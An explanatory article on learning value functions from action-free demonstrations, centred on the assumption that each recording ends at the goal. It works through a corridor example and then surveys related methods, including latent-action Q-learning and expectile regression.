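# Learning value functions from demonstrations by assuming the goal is reached at the end

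## What are rewards, values and demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things out. It receives a number, called the reward, that scores each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the scoring rule, but plenty of people can do the task on camera, producing a recording called a demonstration.

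One way to use these recordings is to learn a value function from them, which estimates how promising each situation is for completing the task. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (Edwards and Isbell, 2019) describes a very simple version that needs only the recorded images, without the demonstrator's actions or any reward. Its motivating example is furniture assembly, where it is better to have the pieces out of the box than in it, and better to have a leg screwed into its base than lying on the floor. Later steps tend to be worth more because less work remains. Others have since taken up the general idea, and *FloMo* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from human video, lists pretraining value functions on such video as an existing line of work.

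### A corridor with five states

In a simple example, a corridor has five positions in a row, A, B, C, D and E, and a walker starts at A. Each position is a *state*, a description of the situation at one moment. In a real task, the state might be the joint angles of a robot arm or a single video frame. An *action* is anything the walker can do in a state, here stepping left, stepping right or staying put. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin, step right on heads and stay put on tails".

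The *reward* is the number the task assigns to a single step or state. In the corridor, the reward is 1 at E and 0 at the other four states, and the walk ends when the walker reaches E. A reward covers only the present moment, so D has the same reward as A even though D is one step from the goal.

The *return* accounts for the future by adding up all rewards still to come, with later ones discounted. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away. A walker who starts at A and always steps right collects 0, 0, 0, 0 and then 1, so the return from A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.656.

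The choice of γ matters more than one might expect. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the two limiting cases: at γ = 0 an agent considers only the immediate reward, and at γ = 1 it weighs all future rewards equally. In the corridor, γ = 0 would give E a return of 1 and every other state 0. Setting γ = 1 would give all five states a return of 1, provided the walker gets to E eventually, and A would look as good as D. Only in between do the numbers climb towards the goal. (Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, as long as the rewards themselves are bounded.)

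The *state value*, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy from there. "Expected" means averaged over chance, since the policy may choose actions at random and the world may be unpredictable. The value depends on the policy, so here are the corridor's values for each of the two policies above.

| State | Reward | V if the walker always steps right | V if the walker tosses a coin |
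|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.656 | 0.448 |
| B | 0 | 0.729 | 0.548 |
| C | 0 | 0.810 | 0.669 |
| D | 0 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns describe the same corridor with the same rewards, and only the walker's behaviour differs. The coin-tosser's values are lower because it takes longer. The *optimal value* of a state is its value under the best possible policy. No policy does better than always stepping right in this corridor, so the third column holds the optimal values. If the coin-tosser gave the demonstration, the last column would hold the *demonstrator's value*. The demonstrator's value differs from the optimal value whenever the demonstrator does worse than the best policy.

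One does not have to add up whole futures to get these numbers. The *Bellman equation* ties the value of each state to the value of the state that comes next:

V(s) = r(s) + γ · V(s′)

Here r(s) is the reward at s and s′ is the next state; where chance is involved, V(s′) is an average over the possible next states. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes value the same way, as the reward obtained at the state plus the discounted value of the expected next state. Nothing comes after E, so V(E) = 1. Then V(D) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, V(C) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on back to A. The coin-tosser moves from D to E half the time and stays at D the other half, so V(D) = 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × V(D)), which gives V(D) of about 0.818. Each state contributes one equation, and for a given policy and rewards the equations have exactly one solution.

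The corridor follows the convention of Edwards and Isbell, in which the goal state itself is worth 1. Many authors instead attach the reward to the action rather than the state, and give the final state a value of 0. The step from D to E would then earn the 1, so D would be worth 1 and A would be worth 0.729. Ranking the states from A to D by value gives the same order under both conventions.

The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose the walker is at C and will always step right after this move. Stepping right leads to D, so Q(C, right) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Staying put gives Q(C, stay) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and stepping left gives Q(C, left) = 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. The largest of these equals V(C) because the policy is optimal.

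As Gammelli and colleagues explain, an agent that has the optimal action values (Q) just picks the action with the highest value. An agent that has only the optimal state values (V) must also look one step ahead, which requires knowing where each action leads. That is easy to know in a corridor, but much harder for a robot that has watched a human hand pour a glass of water.

### What a recording leaves out

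A complete record of the walk would list the state, action and reward at every step. A *state-only demonstration* lists only the states, here A, B, C, D, E. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that use such demonstrations and contrasts them with older ones that need state–action pairs.

Actions are the most obvious thing a demonstration can leave out. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a person who teaches a robot by moving its arm by hand. The robot can log its joint angles, which are states, and the torques at its joints, which are actions. A film of the same person doing the job with their own arm contains no torques. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) points out that humans often learn a task by watching others, without explicit knowledge of the muscle commands involved. Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022) observe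 in *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience* that when the demonstrator and learner have different bodies, the demonstrator's actions may not even be well defined for the learner.

A film also comes without rewards. Its frames have no scores, and none is labelled as the moment when the goal is reached.

The third omission is the demonstrator's intention. The sequence A, B, C, D, E would be the same whether the walker wanted to be at E, wanted to get away from A, or was heading for a room beyond E when the camera stopped.

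Researchers accept these gaps because the data are plentiful. Edwards and Isbell pointed in 2019 to the many existing videos of people, animals and even animated characters doing things we might want a machine to do. *FloMo* describes action-labelled robot demonstrations as expensive and action-free video as abundant. *Ego4WAM* (2026), a study of training robots on first-person human video, explains that labelling human video is expensive because it depends on accurate hand reconstruction, camera tracking and quality control over time, and that failures and noise in the reconstruction reduce the usable data. The study had 12,000 hours of human video with valid action labels, and notes that video without them is available at larger scale. Training on video alone still improved the robots' later performance.

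Videos of human activity are plentiful, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that they still take effort to capture, annotate and curate, and that the people in them have to consent. These videos show motion, contact, changes in objects, and the order in which things happen. Of these, the order is the most important for learning values.

### Four things one can learn from a demonstration

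The most direct way to use a demonstration is to copy the policy. *Behaviour cloning* does this with ordinary supervised learning, fitting a model that predicts the action from the state. In the corridor, the training pairs would be (A, right), (B, right), (C, right) and (D, right). The method is simple and often works well, but its errors compound, because a small error takes the learner to a state that the demonstrations rarely or never covered, where its predictions are worse. Gammelli and colleagues describe one remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner visited, and retrains on the enlarged data. If the demonstration is a video, there is no expert to ask. A more basic limitation is that cloning needs the demonstrator's actions and assumes that the learner can take the same actions with the same effects.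 Burnwal and colleagues note that a robot with a low speed limit cannot learn to mimic a fast one this way.

If the actions are missing, one can try to recover them with an *inverse dynamics model*, which takes two successive states and predicts the action that leads from one to the other. The walker's apprentice could explore the corridor, learn that "right" leads from C to D, and fill in the missing actions in the recording. Cloning then proceeds as usual. *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2020) builds its method on this idea. However, *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), an earlier paper by Edwards, Isbell and two colleagues, argues that learning such a model usually takes many interactions with the environment.

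Newer work often infers *latent actions* instead, which are compact codes for what changed between one frame and the next. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) and *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) both survey methods that learn these codes from unlabelled video. This moves much of the learning out of the robot's own environment, but *Physical AI* cautions that the codes are still pseudo-labels, which someone has to connect to a particular robot's actions.

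*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave driving as a case where this would help, since it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade off the things that matter. Gammelli and colleagues use a similar example. A robot that clones a driver's route across a city learns to turn right at a particular junction, but is stuck at junctions the driver never visited. If it instead infers that the driver prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan its own routes. The reward is therefore appealing as what Ng and Russell called "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task",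 a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Always stepping right is optimal in the corridor if E gives a reward of 1. It is also optimal if E gives 10, if every step spent outside E gives −1, or if all rewards are 0, in which case every policy is optimal. Researchers therefore add a further criterion, such as preferring the reward function that adds the least beyond what the demonstrations support. The standard formulation also scores pairs of state and action, which is a problem when the demonstrations don't include actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) scores pairs of successive states instead. Once the learner has a reward function, it still has to use reinforcement learning to find out how to collect the reward.

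Edwards and Isbell sorted earlier work on action-free demonstrations into methods that learn dynamics and methods that learn rewards (or features for computing them), and proposed learning the value function V directly from the recorded states instead. Chang and colleagues use a kitchen scene to explain why this might be possible. A video of somebody cooking shows that a hand near the microwave's handle is in a better position to open it than a hand near the buttons, even though it does not show which motor commands a robot should issue. Comparing these positions requires only states, which the video contains.

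A value is by definition a sum of rewards, but the recording contains no rewards. Chang and colleagues assume that the rewards are known, arguing that somebody can often label them sparsely with little effort. Without such labels, the recording doesn't determine the values. For the sequence A, B, C, D, E, any five values satisfy the Bellman equation under some set of rewards. A value of 1 for every state works if A to D earn 0.1 each and E earns 1. Values that fall on the way to E, such as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, can work too. So the recording alone can't establish even that later states are better than earlier ones. Edwards and Isbell get this ordering by stipulating that the last state of every demonstration earns 1 and every other state earns 0.

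## How does assuming the goal is at the end turn a demonstration into values?

Edwards and Isbell call their stipulated reward a *surrogate reward* because it stands in for a true reward that nobody recorded. The *end-of-trajectory assumption* is that the last state of every demonstration is the goal. Once every state has a reward, calculating the returns only takes arithmetic.

Suppose a demonstration has T states, numbered from 0 to T − 1. The only reward lies T − t − 1 steps ahead of state number t, so the discounted return from there is

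V(sₜ) = γ^(T−t−1)

where sₜ is short for state number t. In the corridor, T is 5 and γ is 0.9.

| State | t | Steps left | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0.656 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.729 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.81 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 1 |

These targets equal the corridor's optimal values because this walker took the shortest route. The calculation uses only each state's position in the recording, so anyone who knew that the recording had five frames could fill in the last column without looking at the frames.

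The images are first used when a neural network learns to predict the target from the image alone. This is *self-supervised learning*, in which the training labels come from the data rather than from people. Edwards lists the paper under a 2019 workshop on that subject.

### The training loop

The network takes in a state, here an image, and puts out a single number. Edwards and Isbell train it by repeating four operations many times:

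1. Pick a demonstration at random from the collection.
2. Pick a position t in that demonstration at random, with every position equally likely.
3. Compute the target, γ^(T−t−1).
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly, in the direction that reduces the squared difference between the target and the network's output for state t.

Suppose the loop picks C, whose target is 0.81, while the network's current output for C is 0.5. The squared error is 0.31², or about 0.096, and its gradient with respect to the output is 2 × (0.5 − 0.81) = −0.62. If C's value were stored in its own weight, a learning rate of 0.1 would raise it by 0.062, to 0.562, and further visits would bring it closer to 0.81. In a neural network, different images share the same weights, so the update also shifts the values of other images, especially ones that look like C. The network can therefore estimate a value for a frame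 that no demonstration contained.

The published algorithm has an indexing error. The main text numbers the states from 0 to T − 1, but the algorithm box numbers them from 0 to T and keeps the same exponent. The last state's exponent is then −1, so its target is 1/γ, or 1.11 in the corridor. That can't be right, since a return can't exceed 1 when the only reward is a single 1. The other targets are too large by the same factor, so the corridor's targets would be 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 1.11.

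The slip doesn't change the order of the states, so it does little harm if one only wants to compare them. It would matter if one combined the values with rewards of a known size. One can fix it either by stopping at T − 1, as the main text does, or by numbering the states up to T and using the exponent T − t. *To Err is Robotic* (Du, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) discounts the final reward that way in a very similar regression.

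### One state with several targets

In the corridor recording, every state occurs once, so each has one target. But real demonstrators hesitate and double back. If the walker pauses at C for two extra frames, the recording becomes A, B, C, C, C, D, E. C now occurs four, three and two steps from the end, with targets of 0.656, 0.729 and 0.81.

The network must output the same number for C every time, because its input is the same. The number that minimizes the total squared error is the mean of the targets, about 0.732. Training therefore moves the network's output for C towards an average over everything that followed C in the recordings, which is close to the demonstrator's value of C.

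For instance, if the coin-tossing walker recorded a great many walks, the average at C would settle slightly above that walker's value of 0.669. This is because the loop picks a recording first and then a state within it, so each state in a short recording carries more weight than each state in a long one, and short recordings tend to have higher targets.

A value also converts back into a number of steps:

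steps left = log V / log γ

For V = 0.81 and γ = 0.9, this gives the correct 2 steps. For the average of 0.732, it gives 2.96, slightly below the true average of 3, because discounting gives quick finishes more influence than slow ones. The gap widens when the distances differ more. If a state occurs 2 steps from the end in one recording and 20 steps from the end in another, its average target is 0.466, which converts to about 7 steps, while the true average is 11.

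Du and colleagues avoid this with a different surrogate reward, which is −1 for every state before the last and 0 for the last, with no discounting. The corridor's values become −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, and averaging them gives the average number of steps left. They want to detect when a robot is progressing more slowly than the demonstrators did, so a plain step count is convenient.

The discount factor γ has to suit the length of the recordings. A four-second video at 24 frames per second has 96 frames. With γ = 0.9, the target is about 0.00005 for the first frame and only 0.08 one second before the end. A plot of these targets would look flat for most of the video and rise sharply at the end. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.38 for the first frame and 0.79 one second before the end, so the plot would climb throughout. Edwards and Isbell do not state which discount factor they used.

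### What the assumption bundles together

Under the surrogate reward, a recording's targets are the optimal values of the task only if the recording meets four conditions.

The demonstrator has to reach the goal. If the camera stops while the walker is at C, then C is the last state and gets a target of 1, even though it is not the goal. Edwards and Isbell acknowledge this, but argue that the goal will often come at the end, especially in goal-directed tasks. They apply the surrogate reward even to trajectories that do not end at the goal.

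The formula also requires the goal to be reached in the last frame and not before, although Edwards and Isbell motivate their method by observing that demonstrators often achieve the goal "at or near the end". Suppose the camera runs for two more frames after the walker arrives, giving A, B, C, D, E, E, E. The three frames at E get targets of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, although all three show a finished task, and D's target drops from 0.9 to 0.729. The states before the goal keep their order, but they all look further from it than they are.

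The method assumes that nothing matters except reaching the goal. The surrogate reward is 0 at every frame before the goal, so it doesn't penalize damage or mess. The targets depend only on the number of frames left, so someone who pours a drink quickly and splashes the table produces higher targets for the opening frames than someone who pours slowly and keeps the table dry.

The demonstrator also has to be efficient. Edwards and Isbell write that they know how many steps remain because the observations are optimal. They seem to conflate the number of steps the demonstrator had left with the fewest steps anyone would need. Counting the remaining frames in a finished recording gives the first number even if the demonstrator was clumsy, but the second requires an optimal demonstration.

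An inefficient demonstrator harms the method less than a recording that breaks one of the other three conditions. If the walker dawdles but reaches E in the last frame, and reaching E is all that counts, the targets are still correct samples of the demonstrator's value, though not of the optimal value. If the walker never reaches E, the targets are not samples of either.

Many researchers rely on some version of these assumptions. Du and colleagues call it a "common assumption" that the last state of an expert demonstration is a success. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 methods for judging robot behaviour in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They find that methods which take their scale from the order of frames assume that achievement increases with time, which they note is true of successful demonstrations.

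### From perceptual rewards to perceptual values

The idea of giving more reward to later parts of a video is older than the formula. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) used about a dozen smartphone videos of people pouring liquid and about a dozen of people opening doors. Their program cut each video into a few segments of similar-looking frames, which served as the steps of the task. It then trained a classifier to recognise each step, using visual features from an existing image-classification network. In one division of the pouring task, the steps were the scene at rest, the pouring and the full glass.

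To combine the classifiers into one reward, Sermanet and colleagues ignored the opening step and let each later step contribute up to twice as much as the one before it. The reward therefore emphasises the end of the task, as the values of Edwards and Isbell do. However, someone must choose the number of steps, and the result is still a reward, not a value.

An earlier paper by Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi, *Perceptual Reward Functions* (2016), based the reward on how closely the learner's view resembled a picture of the goal. The reward was 1/e^D, where D measures the visual difference between the two pictures, so a perfect match earned 1. For the arcade game Breakout, in which the player clears a wall of bricks, the goal picture was a black screen. This approach needs a goal picture and a measure of visual difference that suits the task, and it doesn't use the steps anyone took to reach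 the goal.

*Emulation and imitation via perceptual goal specifications*, a dissertation by Edwards (2019), traces the development from these perceptual rewards to "Perceptual Value Functions", which are learned from sequences of expert observations without actions. In the version that Edwards and Isbell published, the last frame serves as the goal picture, and each earlier frame is scored by its distance from the last frame in time rather than in appearance. This helps with tasks like furniture assembly, where a half-built chair may look nothing like the finished one. Scoring by time also scales well. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used time-remaining labels to train a large robot model on more than 7,000 hours of recordings.

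### Tests on mazes, pouring and picking things up

Edwards and Isbell tested the value learning on three tasks, and in a separate experiment used the values to train a game-playing agent. The most controlled task was a maze, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right until it reaches a green goal. The demonstrations came from A*, a search algorithm for finding shortest routes. They therefore satisfy all the assumptions: every demonstration reaches the goal, stops there and wastes no moves, and only reaching the goal matters.

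The training set had 1,000 episodes from empty mazes and mazes with obstacles, in sizes from 4×4 to 20×20. Edwards and Isbell then applied the network to unseen 25×25 mazes, which requires some extrapolation. The shortest route between opposite corners is 38 moves in an open 20×20 grid and 48 in an open 25×25 grid, so some cells in the test mazes may be further from the goal than any in the training data.

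Their evidence is a set of heatmaps in which brighter colours mean higher values. They conclude from these that the network can detect where the goal is and infer the values of the states around it. This is encouraging because the network was not trained on these mazes or on any maze as large.

It is hard to tell from a heatmap how accurate the values are, but a maze is one of the few settings where one could check them exactly, because a search from the goal gives the true number of moves from every cell, and hence the correct value. Edwards and Isbell report no such comparison. The most informative cells would be those right beside the goal but behind a wall. If the way around is long, their true value is low, but a network that had only learned to find the green square and estimate the straight-line distance to it would give them high values.

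The other two tests used real video. For pouring, Edwards and Isbell trained on only 10 demonstrations, taken from Sermanet and colleagues' data. On a video outside the training set, the value was low while the glass was empty and rose as it filled. For picking things up, they trained on 60 clips, and the value also rose in the one unseen clip they showed.

But a rising curve on a successful video is weak evidence that the values track the task. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time will agree with the order of the frames, whether or not it tracks the task. A network that scores single images can't count frames, but it can pick up on anything that tends to change as a video goes on, such as the position of a hand. Edwards and Isbell show one unseen video for each of these tasks. They don't report error figures, compare the values with a baseline or include failed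 attempts.

Sermanet and colleagues had tested their pouring rewards more strictly three years earlier, by comparing the classifiers' output with human labels of where each step began and ended. With pouring divided into two steps, the better classifier's output overlapped with the labels by 69.2%, against 31.1% for random guessing. With three steps, the overlap was 49.6%, against 25.1% for random guessing.

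Their test videos also included awkward cases, such as pouring from a closed bottle and pouring into a glass that was already full. With a closed bottle, the arm makes the usual motion and time passes, but the glass doesn't fill. Sermanet and colleagues found that the reward in these cases was reasonably low or high depending on how full the glass was. In one ordinary pour the reward stayed flat, and they suspect the liquid was too transparent for the classifier to detect.

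A similar check was available for picking things up. The clips came from a collection introduced in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017), in which crowdworkers act out captions in videos of two to six seconds. One caption is "Picking [something] up", and another is "Pretending to pick [something] up". Goyal and colleagues added pretend actions so that a network would have to attend to the object instead of relying on cues like the hand's position. If the values rose just as much when someone only pretended to pick up a shoe, that would suggest the network had learned to follow the hand. Edwards and Isbell do not report trying the pretend clips.

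## How are values passed backwards when no actions were recorded?

Counting the frames left in a recording approximates each state's value under the demonstrator's policy. When most demonstrators take a poor route, these values can lead a learner away from a good route that a few of them found.

Suppose a learner stands at a state X and can step either to a fork, F, or to another state, W. Two branches lead from F to the goal. The short one takes 2 steps and the long one takes 6, and nine demonstrators in ten take the long one. From W there is a single path of 4 steps. As in the corridor, γ is 0.9 and the goal is worth 1. F is then worth 0.9² = 0.81 to someone who takes the short branch and 0.9⁶ = 0.531 to someone who takes the long one. The demonstrator's value is the average over all ten:

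V(F) = 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.559

W has a value of 0.9⁴ = 0.656. A learner that steps to the neighbour with the higher value goes to W and reaches the goal 5 steps after leaving X, although it could have reached it in 3 steps through F.

### Why finding the best policy needs actions

*Policy evaluation* means working out how good each state is for someone who follows a given policy. It uses the Bellman equation from the corridor, with the average over next states written out:

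V(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′|s) · V(s′)

Here P(s′|s) is the share of visits to s after which the demonstrator went to s′. Anyone can estimate these shares by counting in the recordings, and at F they are 0.1 and 0.9. The demonstrator's actions do affect them, because each share mixes what the demonstrator chose with how the world responded:

P(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · p(s′|s,a)

In this formula, π(a|s) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. Evaluation uses only the mixture, so it doesn't need to separate the two factors.

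The optimal values, written V*, satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation* instead:

V*(s) = r(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ p(s′|s,a) · V*(s′)

The maximum compares actions, so one has to know where each action leads on its own. A state-only demonstration doesn't contain that.

Edwards and Isbell avoid the problem by assuming that the demonstrators are optimal, in which case both equations have the same solution. Assuming a deterministic world, where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, also avoids it. The best action is then the one that leads to the best next state, and the recordings show next states. Every method below that tries to outperform the demonstrator relies on this in some way.

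### Averaging over whole recordings or single steps

A *backup* computes the value of an earlier state from what came after it. Counting steps from the end is a *Monte Carlo* backup, which uses everything up to the end of the recording. The main alternative, *TD(0)*, uses one observed pair (s, s′) at a time and moves V(s) towards r(s) + γV(s′). This target includes the learner's own current estimate, V(s′), and using such estimates in training targets is called *bootstrapping*.

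After the fork, the first state on the short branch has value 0.9 and the first state on the long branch has value 0.590. Discounting these by one step gives TD(0) targets of 0.81 and 0.531, and their weighted average is again 0.559. Both backups work without actions, but neither finds the optimal value of F.

Monte Carlo and TD(0) differ when data are scarce. Suppose only one recording passes through X, and that walker went to F and took the long branch. Monte Carlo gives X a target of 0.9⁷ = 0.478. TD(0) gives it 0.9 × V(F) = 0.9 × 0.559 = 0.503, which draws on everybody who passed through F, but any error in V(F) spreads to X. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training a humanoid robot that also learns from videos of people, describes the same trade-off. Monte Carlo targets are unbiased if the recordings are complete but can vary a lot, while bootstrapped targets vary less but carry the bias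 of the current estimate. Its developers use Monte Carlo for pretraining because they find it stable on data from many tasks and different bodies.

TD(0) still needs a reward somewhere, so a learner without true rewards must mark the last state with the surrogate reward.

### Making up labels for the missing actions

*Q-learning*, a standard way to learn optimal action values, moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. This update needs an action label for each recorded step. Chang and colleagues studied what happens when those labels are made up.

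If every step gets the same label, the maximum has only one option, and Q-learning turns into TD(0). If the steps out of F instead get two labels, 1 for the short branch and 2 for the long one, then Q(F,1) = 0.81 and Q(F,2) = 0.531. V(F) is therefore 0.81, and the learner at X correctly prefers F. This works even though nobody knows which leg movement label 1 stands for.

Chang and colleagues prove that made-up labels give the right values if they are a *refinement* of the true actions. This requires two things in every state:

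- Each label behaves exactly like some true action, with the same probabilities of next states and rewards.
- Each true action has at least one label that behaves like it.

The match only has to hold within a state. Label 1 can mean "left" at F and "right" at W.

The theorem is that a task has the same optimal values under the refined labels as under the true actions. To prove it, Chang and colleagues group the actions in each state by their effects. The original task and the relabelled task have the same groups. For any policy in one task, they construct a policy in the other that gives each group the same total probability. The two policies then move between states with the same probabilities and collect the same rewards, so they have equal values in every state. If some state had a higher optimal value in one task, translating the policy that achieves it into the other task would give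 a value above that task's optimum, which is a contradiction.

Labels that are too fine are therefore harmless, because duplicating an action doesn't change the maximum over actions, but labels that are too coarse do harm by making Q-learning average over different actions.

A small experiment illustrates this. An agent has to cross a 6×6 grid from the top left to the bottom right, with eight possible moves (including diagonals) and a reward only at the end. Chang and colleagues recorded 20,000 episodes from a deliberately bad demonstrator. It usually followed the edges towards the goal, but whenever it was in the interior it moved away from the goal 90% of the time. They then ran Q-learning with four sets of labels:

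- With the true actions, Q-learning served as the reference case.
- With each true action split at random into four labels, it still recovered the optimal values.
- With one label for everything, it recovered the demonstrator's values, and stepping to the best-looking neighbour gave poor routes.
- With labels that were correct half the time and random otherwise, it also failed to recover the optimal values and gave poor routes.

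### Latent Action Q-learning

In practice the labels have to come from the recordings. *Latent Action Q-learning*, the method of Chang and colleagues, trains a network to predict the next observation from the current one and a label. Most of their tasks use 8 possible labels, and a kitchen task uses 64. For each recorded pair of observations, training tries every label, keeps the one with the smallest prediction error, and improves the prediction for that label. Steps that start in the same place but end in different places therefore tend to receive different labels. Ordinary Q-learning then runs on the labelled data, and the value of a state is its highest action value.

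Chang and colleagues tested the values by comparing them with values learned from the true actions. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of values put the states in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Task | One label for every step | Latent actions | True actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 grid | 0.093 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Freeway (Atari game) | 0.886 | 0.961 | 0.970 |
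| Visual navigation in a building | 0.641 | 0.927 | 0.991 |
| Maze with continuous movement | 0.673 | 0.844 | 0.851 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 0.858 | 0.905 | 0.901 |

The last column compares separate training runs with true actions, so it indicates how much agreement one could hope for. (In the kitchen, training with true actions was unstable, and the reference is a hand-written formula based on the microwave door and the distance to its handle.)

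Latent actions beat a single label in all five tasks, but the size of the gain depends on the demonstrator. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the demonstrator heads for the goal fairly directly, and a single label already gives 0.886. In the grid, where the demonstrator is perverse, a single label gives almost nothing. This difference is expected if a single label recovers the demonstrator's values.

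The reported correlations are probably somewhat inflated. Each is the 95th percentile of the correlations measured during training, which amounts to stopping at a good moment that one can only recognise by comparing with the reference. This applies to every column, so the differences between columns are more informative than the absolute values. Learned labels are also not always necessary. Clustering the steps by how the position changed gave a correlation of 1.000 in the grid, but only 0.490 in the continuous maze.

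Chang and colleagues define the *purity* of a label as the share of its steps that used its most common true action in that state. A single label for the whole grid has a purity of 0.827, yet its values are nearly useless, because a label can have high purity and still hide a rare good action. At the fork F, for example, a single label has a purity of 0.9, and the remaining tenth of its steps take the short branch.

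The test in a simulated building resembles the fork even more closely. It has two goals, one near the start and one further away. Half the recordings take a roundabout path to the near goal, 49.5% go to the far goal, and only 0.5% take the best path to the near goal. Chang and colleagues used the learned values to guide existing low-level controllers and scored the resulting paths by success and efficiency, with 1 as the best score.

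| How the values were learned | Score | Extra interactions with the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation (a single label) | 0.53 | 0 |
| Latent actions | 0.82 | 0 |
| Actions inferred by an inverse dynamics model | 0.95 | 40,000 |

Latent actions close about 70% of the gap between policy evaluation and the inverse model without any practice in the building. The comparison favours methods that distinguish actions, because the recordings were designed to show why knowing the actions matters.

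These experiments test the backup but not the assumption that trajectories end at the goal, because Chang and colleagues use observed rewards, which show when a recording reached the goal. A better backup might make a false surrogate reward more harmful, since taking a maximum would favor whichever recording stopped earliest.

### Giving values to pairs of states

One can also leave out the labels altogether and let the next state play the part of the action. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Q(s,s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients*, define Q(s,s′) as the value of moving from s to a neighbouring state s′ and acting optimally from then on:

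Q(s,s′) = r + γ · max Q(s′,s″)

The maximum runs over the neighbours s″ of s′. At the fork, the pair that starts the short branch gets 0.81 and the one that starts the long branch gets 0.531, so the best next state is the first one on the short branch. Edwards and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world the highest Q(s,s′) in each state equals the highest Q(s,a).

The difficulty is knowing which states are neighbours. A state in a grid has only a few, but a robot has infinitely many possible next positions. Edwards and colleagues train a second network to propose the next state with the highest value. Without a check, this network proposes impossible jumps to states whose values are too high. In an 11×11 grid, its planned route ran along the diagonal and off the edge, although the agent could only move up, down, left and right. They therefore check each proposal with a model that predicts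 where the agent would really end up. This model normally takes an action as input. For recordings without actions, they give it the value Q(s,s′) instead, reasoning that different values often indicate different next states.

Q(s,s′) can learn from very bad recordings. In one task, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and recordings of a completely random policy scored 8.6 on average. Edwards and colleagues trained on these recordings, including their rewards, and used a few steps in the environment to learn which action leads to which state. The resulting agent scored 1,000, while a method that imitates the recordings scored 31. With expert recordings, imitation scored 1,000 and Q(s,s′) scored 3. Edwards and colleagues suggest that their method needs recordings in which every state has some chance of appearing, and an expert visits very few states. Counting steps from the end, by contrast,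 works best with expert recordings.

Proposing a complete next state is especially hard for images. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2026), in *Action-Free Offline-to-Online RL via Discretised State Policies*, simplify the problem by recording only whether each number in the state goes up, goes down or stays about the same. They use states and rewards to learn a value for each combination of changes, and add a penalty that lowers the values of changes the data don't contain. The method works with states of up to 78 numbers, but it loses detail, so it can't distinguish between two actions that produce the same pattern of ups and downs.

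### Leaning towards the better outcomes

A third approach needs neither labels nor proposals. It keeps the TD(0) target but changes how the learner averages targets. Ordinary regression gives equal weight to targets above and below the current estimate. *Expectile regression* multiplies the squared error by a weight τ if the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ if it is below. The result is the ordinary mean when τ = 0.5 and approaches the highest target in the data as τ approaches 1. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced this to approximate the maximum over actions without evaluating any action that the data don't contain.

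At the fork, the estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

τ × 0.1 × (0.81 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 × (V − 0.531)

This gives V(F) = 0.671 for τ = 0.9 and 0.787 for τ = 0.99. The learner at X prefers F once V(F) exceeds 0.656, which happens at a τ of about 0.88. If only one demonstrator in a hundred took the short branch, the same effect would require a τ of about 0.99. No single τ suits every fork, and a very high τ also makes the estimate sensitive to targets that are mistakenly too high.

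Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, apply the idea to observed pairs (s, s′) without actions. They don't assume that a recording ends at its goal. Instead, they pick states from the recordings as possible goals and learn values for all of them. For each pair and each goal, they ask whether the step went better than the current values predicted:

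A = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

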